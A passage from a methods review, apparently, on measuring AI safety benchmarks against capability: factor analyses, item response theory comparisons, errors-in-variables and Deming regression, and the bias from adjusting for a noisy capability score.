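Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with the two-parameter formula, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every item they kept. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

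They interpret the three factors as follows:

- Refusal strictness covers three tests of refusing harmful requests: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which disguises the requests in literary styles. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, falls at the opposite end of the same factor.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, another set of requests that models should refuse.
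- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a set of health-related requests.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlated at just 0.01, while refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65. The number of factors is less certain than the headline suggests, because different criteria favoured two or three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. Noise in the ability estimates pulls the correlations between benchmarks towards zero, as it does with ordinary scores, but the effect is probably slight because most of the benchmarks have 200 or more items.

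The results give little support for averaging safety benchmarks into one score. The average correlation among the eight is only 0.10, because some of them reward opposite behaviour. An average of the eight would have a reliability of 0.47, by the same formula that gave the 12-benchmark capability composite a reliability of 0.96. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raises the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78 and gives a composite of the three a reliability of 0.91. But the reversed score rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so this composite measures strictness rather than safety.

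The study derived these three factors from safety scores alone, without capability benchmarks, so it cannot establish that any of them is independent of capability. Independence is most doubtful for the truthfulness factor, because the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA correlates highly with capability, although this study scored written answers. If that factor largely measured capability, its correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness would mean that more capable models are no stricter than others.

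The correlation between refusal and capability depends on which models are tested. Ren and colleagues found that refusing HarmBench requests without jailbreaks had a capability correlation of −0.18 among chat models but −0.66 among base models. A factor analysis of safety and capability benchmarks, run on the same models, would test whether refusal and capability share a common factor.

### One shared trait or two

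Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. They excluded four benchmarks on which the top models were too close to the median model and four on which the rankings seemed to depend on output format, leaving 48.

They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and averaged the rank correlations within and between groups. Capability benchmarks, except those for summarisation, correlated consistently with one another whether or not they shared a concept. Safety benchmarks did not correlate consistently, and many pairs among tests of refusal, of bias and of detecting unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Such a group may have no common factor for a nested test to compare with capability.

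Desai and colleagues then used item response theory to test pairs of benchmarks:

1. Combine the two benchmarks' right and wrong answers in one table, with equal numbers of items from each, and withhold 20% of the entries.
2. Fit a model that gives each AI model one ability across both benchmarks.
3. Fit another that gives each AI model a separate ability on each benchmark.
4. Compare how well the two predict the withheld entries.

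Prediction was measured by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows the average gain from using separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks | 0.012 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and capability | 0.016 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
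| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

One shared ability predicts answers on an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark nearly as well as two separate abilities do. Using two abilities improves prediction by 0.012, the same gain as for two capability benchmarks. This agrees with the thirteenth-benchmark calculation, in which ETHICS had the correlation expected of an ordinary capability test. The agreement is more persuasive because the two analyses used different models and methods.

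The gains need careful interpretation because both versions also estimate how hard each item is. Item difficulty alone predicts many of the answers, so estimating the models' abilities better can add only a little. A gain of 0.012 is small, but comparing it with the gains for other pairs is more informative than comparing it with zero. Noise also gives the shared ability an advantage, because each separate ability is estimated from half as many items, which makes the estimate less precise and its predictions less accurate.

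Refusal and over-refusal gained far more from being modelled with separate abilities, and Desai and colleagues treat them as distinct concepts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues placed HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard at opposite ends of a single factor. The two results may be compatible. Desai and colleagues used a one-parameter formula that gives every item the same discrimination, so it cannot represent a trait that improves performance on one benchmark and worsens it on the other. They therefore reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour before comparing them with capability. Refusal and over-refusal are also strongly and inversely related, so much of the 0.062 gain could come from opposite scoring directions. A single tendency to refuse might explain both, though a developer would still want to report them separately because people care about both kinds of mistake.

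Assuming equal discriminations is a simplification. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold between items on each of their eight safety benchmarks.

The 95% interval for ethics and capability, 0.012 to 0.014, is very narrow because Desai and colleagues computed it by resampling questions while keeping the same 53 models. It describes how the result might change with other questions, but the result could change considerably more with other models.

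## Regressing safety on capability when both are noisy

Ren and colleagues want developers to claim progress on safety only where safety has improved relative to capability. A correlation can't show whether a particular model has done this, but a regression can. The slope is how much the average safety score changes as capability rises, and each model's residual is the gap between its safety score and the score its capability predicts. A regression also needs only one safety score and one capability score per model.

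Ordinary least squares, the standard regression method, assumes that the predictor is measured without error. If capability scores are noisy, even a safety benchmark that measures only capability will leave residuals that look like a separate property.

### Equation error

An errors-in-variables model keeps the real relationship apart from the noise:

true safety = intercept + slope × true capability + equation error

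As before, the observed scores S and C are the true scores plus noise. Equation error is the scatter around the line that would remain even without that noise. *Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics program, sets out the same model in different symbols. It includes an example from Wayne Fuller's 1987 textbook *Measurement Error Models*, in which corn yield depends on soil nitrogen. The error in the soil tests is noise. Fields with the same nitrogen would still differ in yield because of rain or pests, and this variation is equation error.

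For a safety benchmark, equation error means that equally capable models differ in their true safety scores. Asking whether the benchmark measures something distinct from capability then amounts to asking whether the variance of the equation error is above zero. But a positive variance need not reflect safety, and may even come from a curved relationship that a straight line doesn't fit.

The scores alone can't answer the question. They supply five summary figures: two means, two variances and a covariance. As Gillard (2010), in *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*, points out, the model has six unknowns even without equation error, and equation error adds a seventh. Researchers therefore need two facts from outside, and the natural ones are the noise variances of the two scores, which they can estimate from repeated runs or split halves. With those,

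slope = covariance of S and C ÷ (variance of C − capability noise variance)

equation-error variance = variance of S − slope × covariance of S and C − safety noise variance

Dividing the equation-error variance by the variance of S gives the unique reliable variance from the section on disattenuation.

### What least squares gets wrong

Suppose a safety benchmark measures only capability. True capability has a variance of 1, true safety scores depend on it with a slope of 0.8 and no equation error, and each observed score has a noise variance of 0.1. The panel is large enough that sampling error is negligible. The observed variances are then 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 for capability and 0.8² + 0.1 = 0.74 for safety, and the covariance is 0.8.

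Least squares divides the covariance by the observed variance of capability, so the slope is 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or 0.73. The table shows the effect of each source of noise.

| Noise in | Least-squares slope | Residual variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither score | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Safety only | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.86 |
| Capability only | 0.73 | 0.058 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.158 | 0.79 |

R² is the share of the variance in safety scores that the regression line accounts for. With noise in both scores, it is 0.79, so 21% of the variance looks specific to safety, although none of it is.

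Noise in safety scores adds to the residual but leaves the slope alone. Noise in capability does more damage, because it multiplies the slope by the reliability of the capability score, here 0.91. The flattened line then explains less of the real variation in safety, and the part it misses ends up in the residual. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), two statisticians who wrote a standard textbook on measurement error, give the formula in a short course. In the terms used here it is

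residual variance = equation error + safety noise + (1 − reliability of C) × slope² × variance of true capability

In the example, this is 0 + 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.64 × 1, or 0.158. The effect grows quickly as reliability falls. Carroll and Ruppert simulate a predictor whose noise variance equals its true variance. With a true slope of 1 and a true residual variance of 0.11, their formulas give a least-squares slope of 0.5 and a residual variance of 0.61.

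The flattened slope also biases the residuals of individual models. In the example, a model's residual rises on average by 0.07 for each unit of true capability, so the most capable models appear slightly safer than their capability predicts. On a benchmark where safety falls with capability, they would appear slightly less safe than predicted.

If the true slope is zero, the least-squares slope is still zero when both scores are noisy, so the usual test for whether safety is related to capability remains valid. Noise only makes a real relationship harder to detect.

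### Deming regression

Least squares minimises vertical distances from the line, as if all the error were in the safety scores. Deming regression allows for horizontal error too. According to Gillard, Adcock worked out the case of equal error variances in the late 1800s, Kummel extended it to any known ratio a year later, and the method took its name from a later book by Deming. It requires the error ratio k, which is the safety noise variance divided by the capability noise variance:

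slope = [V(S) − k × V(C) + √((V(S) − k × V(C))² + 4k × cov²)] ÷ (2 × cov)

V is an observed variance and cov is the covariance of the two scores. In the example, k is 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1, and V(S) − V(C) is 0.74 − 1.1, or −0.36. The square root is 1.64, so the slope is (−0.36 + 1.64) ÷ 1.6, or exactly 0.8. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (Fontanari and Santos, 2026) proves that the correct ratio always recovers the true slope in a large enough sample.

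The next step is to compare the residual with the noise that one would expect around this line:

expected noise = safety noise + slope² × capability noise = 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.164

The residual variance around the Deming line is also 0.164, which leaves no variance to attribute to equation error. Least squares gives a smaller residual variance, 0.158, because it minimizes vertical residuals. The Deming line is still the correct one, so a smaller residual does not indicate a better fit here.

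The comparison requires both noise variances, not just their ratio. Deming regression also has no simple formula for its standard errors, as *Robust estimation of carbon dioxide airborne fraction under measurement errors* (2024) notes, so researchers usually need a bootstrap to get a confidence interval.

### A wrong error ratio

If the researcher overstates the ratio, the slope comes out too shallow, and if the researcher understates it, too steep. In the example, where the correct ratio is 1, the results are:

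| Assumed ratio | Slope |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (all the noise is in capability) | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited (all the noise is in safety) | 0.73 |

The bottom row gives the slope from an ordinary least squares regression of safety on capability. The top row gives the reciprocal of the slope from regressing capability on safety. If the errors are independent, the true slope must lie between these two values, and the scores alone can't narrow the range further.

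People who don't know the ratio of the error variances often set it to 1, which gives orthogonal regression. This is dangerous with benchmark scores because researchers tend to standardise them. If both scores have a variance of 1, orthogonal regression gives a slope of exactly 1 or −1, whatever the strength of the correlation. A safety benchmark with a capability correlation of 0.10 would get the same slope as one with a correlation of 0.90. Reduced major axis regression, a popular method in biology, ignores the strength of the correlation even when scores aren't standardised, because its slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations with the sign of the covariance. Fontanari and Santos warn that this method reliably produces a slope from pure noise.

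### Equation error left out

Even the right noise ratio gives the wrong slope if there is equation error. In *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models*, Carroll and Ruppert argue that users often forget equation error and so typically overestimate the slope. Adding equation error to the example shows how:

| Equation-error variance | Least squares | Deming with a ratio of 1 |
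|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The true slope is 0.80 in every row. According to a formula from Fontanari and Santos, when the equation-error variance is above about 0.14, the Deming slope is further from the true slope than the least-squares slope is.

Deming regression treats all vertical scatter as noise, so the ratio has to include equation error as well as safety noise. With an equation-error variance of 0.1, the correct ratio is (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 0.1, or 2, which brings the slope back to 0.80. But the equation-error variance is what the researcher is trying to find out. A researcher who knew only that the noise ratio was 1 would get a slope of 0.85 and infer a noise variance of 0.16 in each score instead of 0.1. They would attribute the extra scatter to noise, when it came from the benchmark measuring something besides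 capability.

Deming regression is a poor default for safety benchmarks because equation error is the quantity of interest. A safer approach is to estimate the slope with a method that needs only the capability noise, then use the safety noise to split the remaining variance into measurement noise and equation error.

### Other ways to recover the slope

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
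|---|---|---|
| Reliability-corrected slope | The capability noise variance | Low reliability, or a reliability from another panel |
| Regression calibration | The capability noise variance, for each model if it varies | Noise that depends on true capability or on safety |
| Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) | The capability noise variance and a curve to extrapolate | Low reliability |
| Weighting by standard errors | A standard error for each model on both scores | Scores near 0 or 100%, or equation error left out |
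| Instrument | Another capability score with independent errors | Errors that the two capability scores share |

The reliability-corrected slope is the simplest of these. Dividing the least-squares slope of 0.727 by the capability reliability of 0.909 gives 0.80, and neither safety noise nor equation error affects the result. *Estimation of a Structural Linear Regression Model with a Known Reliability Ratio* (Bolfarine and Cordani, 1993) covers the statistical theory when the reliability is known exactly.

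Carroll and Ruppert call it a bad idea to borrow a reliability estimate from another study. Their example is a diet questionnaire used in two American health studies. It was about equally noisy in both, since the variance of the difference between repeated answers was 47 in one and 45 in the other. But the variance of the sum was 152 in the first and 296 in the second, because people's true diets varied more there. These figures imply reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.74. A researcher who must borrow from another model panel should therefore take the noise variance and use it to compute the reliability for their own panel.

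When reliability is low, the correction also magnifies other errors in the estimate. Carroll and Ruppert describe a study of saturated fat and breast cancer in which noise made up over three quarters of the variance in measured fat intake. The uncorrected coefficient was −0.97, which seemed to show a protective effect, and correction changed it to −4.67, with a 95% interval from −10.37 to −1.38. The uncorrected coefficient depended heavily on the three women with the highest recorded intake, none of whom had cancer. When those three were recoded as having cancer, it shrank to −0.53. Osborne (2003), in *Effect Sizes and the Disattenuation of Correlation and Regression Coefficients*, advises researchers to consider better measures or other methods when reliability is below 0.70.

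#### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each observed capability score with the best estimate of the true score:

calibrated score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

In the example, a model that scores 1.1 above the mean gets a calibrated score 1.0 above it. Regressing safety on the calibrated scores gives a slope of 0.80. With one predictor and equal noise for every model, this is the same as dividing the uncorrected slope by the reliability.

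Calibrating the capability scores corrects the slope but leaves the residuals unchanged. The calibrated scores are the observed scores on a compressed scale, so R² is still 0.79 and the residual variance is still 0.158. Treating the residuals as a safety property would therefore be the same mistake as before. A researcher still has to subtract the variance expected from noise, which here is 0.1 from safety and 0.058 from capability.

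Calibration is more useful when some models' scores are noisier than others, because each model can have its own reliability. It assumes that the noise is unrelated to true capability and doesn't help predict safety once true capability is known. In nutrition research, *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* adds that calibration needs a linear relationship and residuals with constant variance, which may require transforming the data, for example by taking logarithms. Percentage scores often don't have constant variance, because sampling noise shrinks near 0% and 100%.

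#### SIMEX

SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation) estimates what the slope would be if capability were measured without error. The researcher adds random noise to the capability scores, refits the line, and repeats this many times for several amounts of added noise. The researcher then plots the average slope against the total noise and extends the curve back to zero noise.

In the example, the slope is 0.727 with the original noise, 0.667 with twice as much and 0.615 with three times as much. With two intermediate points added, extending a straight line back to zero noise gives 0.78 and a quadratic curve gives 0.797, both close to 0.80. If the capability reliability were only 0.5, the quadratic would give 0.60, because the true curve bends more sharply near zero noise than a quadratic can.

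*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) compared regression calibration with simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) in simulations where the noise variance estimate was correct. Regression calibration had a median bias of 0.8%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. SIMEX had a median bias of −19.0% and interval coverage of 85%, though its estimates varied slightly less from sample to sample. The smallest sample had 125 cases, so the comparison doesn't directly cover panels of 20 to 40 models. There is little reason to prefer SIMEX for fitting a straight line. It is more useful for complicated analyses with no correction formula.

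#### Weighting by each model's own standard error

If each model has its own standard errors, generalised Deming regression can use them. *A Novel Two-stage Deming Regression Framework with Applications to Association Analysis* (2024) credits York with developing this method. In its basic form, the researcher finds the line that minimises the sum, across models, of

(S − intercept − slope × C)² ÷ (safety standard error² + slope² × capability standard error²)

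If the standard errors are right and there is no equation error, the sum should be close to the number of models minus 2. A much larger sum is evidence of equation error.

A safety score of 99% on a 100-item benchmark has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and a score of 50% has one of 5 points. Ignoring capability noise, the model at 99% would get 25 times the weight of the model at 50%. A model at 100% would have a standard error of zero on the usual formula, and so unlimited weight. Adding the equation-error variance to the denominator of each weight, and estimating it together with the line by maximum likelihood, fixes this. If equation error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the model at 99% gets only about twice the weight of the one at 50%.

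#### A second set of capability benchmarks

An instrument is another variable that is related to true capability but not to the noise in the capability score. A second set of capability benchmarks can serve as one:

slope = covariance of S and C₂ ÷ covariance of C₁ and C₂

Here C₁ is the original capability score and C₂ is the score from the second set. In the example, both covariances are free of noise, and the slope is 0.8 ÷ 1. The researcher doesn't need to know any noise variance. They could split Ren and colleagues' 12 capability benchmarks into two sets of six, whose scores would correlate at about 0.93 if all 12 benchmarks were equally related.

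Splitting the safety benchmark in two as well gives the equation error:

equation-error variance = covariance of S₁ and S₂ − (covariance of S and C₁ × covariance of S and C₂) ÷ covariance of C₁ and C₂

S₁ and S₂ are the scores on the two halves, on the same scale as S. Using two scores is an example of the "double measurement design" that Brunner and Lim (2007) recommend in *Structural equation models for regression with measurement error*, in which researchers measure every variable twice with independent errors.

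The method fails if the errors are not independent. If noise in C₁ also affects C₂, perhaps because both sets use the same answer format, it inflates their covariance and makes the estimated slope too shallow. The second set must also be related to safety only through true capability. If it included reading tests with long passages and the safety benchmark also used long passages, the slope would be too steep, because the formula would attribute to capability some variance that comes from skill at reading long texts.

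An older shortcut, proposed by Wald, needs no second set. It divides the models at the median of the predictor and draws a line through the averages of the two halves. But noise in the predictor affects which models land in the upper half, so the grouping is not independent of the noise. Gillard reports that Pakes proved the method generally underestimates the slope.

### A price index for AI services

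*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses noisy capability scores to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. It regresses the log of a model's posted price per token on its capability, with a separate effect for each month, so the month effects show how prices change at constant capability. The capability scale combines 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Some models have many scores and others very few, so the standard errors of the capability estimates range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135.

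Zhu treats the noise in three ways. The first, "point estimates", uses each capability score as if it were exact. The second, regression calibration, moves each score towards the average of the models released in the same month. The study estimates the variance of true capability around that average at 0.275, so a model with the median standard error keeps 94% of its distance from the average, and one with the largest keeps 2%. The third, "plausible values", takes 20 random draws per model from the range of capabilities that fit its benchmark scores.

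| Treatment | Price gradient | Annual fall in log price (95% interval) | Gradient without six suspect benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.42 |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.43 |
| Point estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.48 |

The price gradient is the rise in log price for each standard deviation of capability. The annual falls are about 40%, 53% and 59%.

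Plausible values give the lowest gradient because they are drawn without using price, which biases the relationship between price and capability towards zero. Drawing random values around noisy scores is like the simulation step of SIMEX without the extrapolation. Regressing safety scores on such draws to allow for uncertainty in capability would also flatten the slope, unless the draws were conditioned on the safety scores.

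Correcting for noise should make a slope steeper, but regression calibration lowered the gradient from 1.00 to 0.82. This may be because the standard errors are unequal. Calibration pulls poorly measured models towards the average, so well-measured ones have more influence on the slope, and price may rise less steeply with capability among them. The noise may also violate the method's assumptions. Zhu says it is unknown which treatment is right for these data and reports all three. The results also depend on which average the scores are pulled towards. Using one average for all models lowered the annual fall from 0.75 to 0.63.

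The choice of benchmarks mattered at least as much. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998) but roughly halved the slope under both calibration and point estimates. A slope depends on the distances between models' scores as well as their order, so a capability scale that works for rank correlations may not work for regression.

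### What 20 to 40 models can show

With 26 models, the least-squares slope in the worked example has a standard error of about 0.08, close to the 0.07 bias that the correction removes. The corrected slope has a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.97. In simulations with 25 cases, Fontanari and Santos found almost no conditions in which orthogonal regression had the smallest average squared error, and least squares often did best when the true slope was modest and the outcome was noisy. With this few models, correcting the slope for error in a fairly reliable capability score changes little.

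The correction matters more for the residual, but chance affects the corrected residual too. If there is no equation error and the researcher knows both noise variances, 95% of panels of 26 models would give an estimated equation-error variance between about −0.08 and 0.10. About half the estimates would be negative even though a true variance cannot be, which is normal when the true value is close to zero.

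The next table shows the smallest amount of equation error that a 5% test would detect with 80% probability. It uses the example's slope and noise variances and the standard chi-squared approximation.

| Models | Detectable equation error, as a share of true safety variance | Matching true correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 0.87 |
| 26 | 21% | 0.89 |
| 40 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.95 |

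A panel of 20 to 40 models can therefore show that a benchmark is distinct if capability predicts less than about three quarters of its true variance. A panel that size can't reliably distinguish a benchmark that measures only capability from one where capability fails to predict 10% of the variance. The nested test for factor models needed 77 models to detect a true correlation of 0.90, while this test needs about 30, mainly because it treats the noise variances as known.

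The noise variances are rarely known accurately. If the safety noise variance were really 0.2 and the researcher entered 0.1, the formula would give an equation-error variance of 0.1 for a benchmark that has none. Estimating the noise from reruns that don't vary the graders or prompts could easily cause an error of that size, and adding more models to the regression would not correct it.

Wang and colleagues' misalignment test has a correlation of −0.44 with capability across 21 models. With no equation error, the correlation would be −√(0.97 × reliability of the test), which is −0.97 with the higher reliability estimate of 0.98 and −0.82 with the lower one of 0.70. The 95% interval around −0.44 extends only to −0.73, so under either estimate the test registers something that capability doesn't predict. How much it registers is less certain, because equation error would make up 78% of the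 observed variance under the higher estimate and 50% under the lower one.

But the interval around the reliability estimate of 0.70 extends down to 0.27. If reliability were that low, a correlation of −0.51 would be enough for capability to account for all the true variance, and the data can't rule out that possibility. Testing the same 21 models in more scenarios would reduce this uncertainty more directly than adding models.

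## Controlling for a noisy capability score

Researchers usually defend a safety benchmark that correlates with capability by showing that it still predicts some outcome, such as how often jailbreaks succeed, after adjusting for a capability score. Psychologists call this incremental validity. But when the capability score is noisy, the adjustment removes only part of capability's influence. Epidemiologists call the remaining influence residual confounding, and it can make a benchmark that measures only capability appear to add information.

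### What the adjustment leaves behind

The adjustment is usually a partial correlation, or a regression with both scores as predictors. With S for the safety score, C for the capability score and Y for the outcome, the partial correlation is

adjusted r = [r(S,Y) − r(S,C) × r(Y,C)] ÷ √[(1 − r(S,C)²) × (1 − r(Y,C)²)]

The product r(S,C) × r(Y,C) is the correlation that S and Y would have if the capability score accounted for everything they share. The formula subtracts this product from the correlation between S and Y, then rescales the remainder to the variance in S and Y that the capability score doesn't predict.

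Suppose that S and Y each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and share nothing else. Their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the capability score were free of noise, the formula would subtract 0.64 from 0.64 and give zero. Noise shrinks both correlations with the capability score, so the formula subtracts too little:

| Reliability of the capability score | Correlation of S and of Y with it | Amount subtracted from 0.64 | Adjusted correlation |
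|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Suppose two models have the same capability score, but one was lucky on the test and the other unlucky. The unlucky model is really more capable, so it will tend to do better on both the safety benchmark and the outcome. With a reliability of 0.80, a fifth of the variance in true capability remains among models with equal capability scores, and so does a fifth of the 0.64, or about 0.13. The rescaling then doubles this to 0.26.

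The false correlation can be larger when the safety benchmark is just another capability test. If the safety and capability scores both measure capability with a reliability of 0.97, and the outcome again correlates at 0.8 with true capability, the adjusted correlation is 0.16. With reliabilities of 0.80, it is 0.34. The safety benchmark does improve the prediction here, but a second MMLU would improve it just as much, because two noisy capability tests measure capability better than one.

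Researchers have known about this problem since at least the 1930s. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1965), in *Control of spurious association and the reliability of the controlled variable*, dealt with it in a four-page article. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, reproduce his equation, which in the terms used here is

adjusted r = [r(S,Y) − reliability of C × R(S) × R(Y)] ÷ √[(1 − reliability of C × R(S)²) × (1 − reliability of C × R(Y)²)]

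R(S) and R(Y) are the correlations of the safety score and the outcome with true capability. If the capability score's reliability is close to zero, the equation gives almost the unadjusted correlation, however strongly capability affects both.

### Why a larger panel makes it worse

As with a raw correlation, testing more models makes the adjusted correlation more precise without removing the bias. In the example with a reliability of 0.80, the estimate converges to 0.26. As the standard error shrinks, the estimate is more likely to be significantly different from zero. The table gives the approximate chance of a significant result at the 5% level, assuming the models are independent.

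| Models | Reliability 0.97 | Reliability 0.90 | Reliability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| 40 | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| 100 | 8% | 32% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 36% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4,000 | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

All of these findings would be false. With 20 to 40 models and a capability score as reliable as MMLU's, the error rate is close to the test's nominal 5%. On a public leaderboard with 4,000 models, the same score would produce a false finding most of the time.

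Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, brought the problem to wide attention with an example about ice cream. Ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a highly significant correlation of 0.33. The false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

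They also calculated error rates for combinations of sample size, correlation and reliability typical of various sciences. With 30 cases, correlations of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 7%. With 3,000 cases and weaker correlations of 0.3, it was 16% at a reliability of 0.8 and 48% at 0.4. With 30,000 cases and correlations of 0.2, it was 25% and 76% at the same two reliabilities.

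One scenario that Westfall and Yarkoni consider resembles the benchmark debate. A researcher finds that two scores each predict an outcome after adjusting for the other, and concludes that they measure different things. Westfall and Yarkoni assumed that both scores in fact measured the same property with a reliability of 0.8, and that this property correlated at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the scores measure different things more than 65% of the time.

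Miles, Schwartz and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect*, explain that noise in the variable of interest (here, the safety score) somewhat reduces a test's power but generally doesn't change its false-positive rate, while noise in the control variable (here, the capability score) can raise that rate. In their simulations with 5,000 cases, standard regression had a false-positive rate of 5% when the control variable was free of noise, 64% when its reliability was 0.90 and practically 100% when its reliability was 0.70.

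A more reliable safety benchmark therefore makes false findings more likely if the capability score stays as noisy as before. Sorjonen and colleagues found this in simulations. Their false-positive rate was 52% with 100 cases, reliabilities of 0.8 throughout, and correlations of 0.85 with the true control variable.

Some statisticians dislike framing the problem around false positives. Gelman (2017), in *Problems with “incremental validity”*, doubts that effects are ever exactly zero, though he endorses the warning about noisy controls. Noisy controls make the estimates wrong even if nobody runs a significance test. In one example from Westfall and Yarkoni, the true adjusted correlation was 0.01. With 100 cases, reliabilities of 0.4 and a strong influence from the control variable, the average estimate was 0.22, and 95% of estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40.

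### Correcting the partial correlation

If the researcher knows the reliability of the capability score, a small change to the formula removes the bias:

corrected r = [reliability of C × r(S,Y) − r(S,C) × r(Y,C)] ÷ √[(reliability of C − r(S,C)²) × (reliability of C − r(Y,C)²)]

In the example with a reliability of 0.80, the first term is 0.80 × 0.64, or 0.51, which equals the product of the two capability correlations, so the corrected value is zero. Correcting for noise in the safety score and the outcome too would change only the denominator, which would move a positive value further from zero but couldn't make it negative. Of the three reliabilities, only that of the capability score therefore affects whether anything is left after adjusting for capability.

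The corrected correlation can be very sensitive to the control variable's reliability. In Osborne's example, three scores all correlate with one another at 0.70, so the ordinary adjusted correlation is 0.41. The corrected value is 0.23 if the control variable has a reliability of 0.80, zero if it has 0.70 and −0.64 if it has 0.60. A researcher who put the reliability at 0.60 when it was 0.70 could report a strong negative relationship that doesn't exist.

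Because of this, it is often more useful to work backwards and ask how reliable the capability score must be for anything to remain. The corrected value is zero when

reliability of C = r(S,C) × r(Y,C) ÷ r(S,Y)

In Osborne's example, the required reliability is 0.49 ÷ 0.70, or 0.70. If the capability score is more reliable than that, the safety score adds information beyond capability. Sorjonen and colleagues propose a stricter version that allows for sampling error by using the end of the adjusted effect's confidence interval that is closest to zero. With 100 models, the required reliability in Osborne's example would rise from 0.70 to 0.81. With 26 models it would be 0.98, which few capability scores could reach. Sorjonen and colleagues applied the method to a published claim that frailty and depression independently affect the quality of life of elderly heart patients. The claim needed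 reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.85, and it is unclear whether the questionnaires were that reliable.

A related test from the same paper checks whether the adjusted effect is larger than noise alone would produce. In the simulation with a 52% false-positive rate, this test brought the rate down to 4%, but it was also much less able to detect real effects. The standard test had an 80% chance of detecting a true adjusted effect of 0.12. For the stricter test to have the same chance, the effect had to be 0.64.

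Westfall and Yarkoni recommend latent-variable models. They compared these with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Three traits, including extraversion, appear in both questionnaires and are supposed to be the same in each. Both versions of a trait often seemed to predict behaviour independently in the ordinary regressions, but almost never did in the latent-variable models.

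Miles and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require a reliability estimate. If the safety score has no effect of its own, it is connected to the outcome only through capability, so the outcome can serve as an instrument for true capability. In their simulations, the false-positive rate stayed near 5% when the model behind the test was correct. But the test also requires another, noise-free background variable, and they tried it on samples of 1,000 to 10,000, so it isn't practical for a panel of 20 models.

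### When an imperfect adjustment still helps

Adjusting for a noisy capability score is usually better than not adjusting. In the first example, capability accounted for all of the unadjusted correlation of 0.64, and adjusting for a score with a reliability of 0.80 still reduced it to 0.26. In a linear regression with independent noise, the slope after an imperfect adjustment always lies between the unadjusted slope and the perfectly adjusted one.

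Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, prove a similar result that doesn't require straight-line relationships. They consider the effect of a yes-or-no treatment on an outcome. Translated to benchmarks, the treatment might be whether a model passes a safety test, and their conditions are roughly these:

- The noise in the capability score is unrelated to the safety result and the outcome once true capability is known.
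- The chance of passing the safety test, and the average outcome, each move in only one direction as true capability rises.
- More capable models tend to get higher capability scores, as they would if the noise were normally distributed.

A test of harmful behaviour could easily violate the second condition. AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, along with refusals. In Wang and colleagues' audit, its highest safety score, 0.89, was for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA. If weak models fail at harmful tasks, stronger ones complete them and the strongest refuse, safety scores will fall and then rise as capability increases. The guarantee then no longer applies, and an adjustment that assumes a straight line or a trend in only one direction will miss much of capability's influence, even if the capability score is perfectly reliable.

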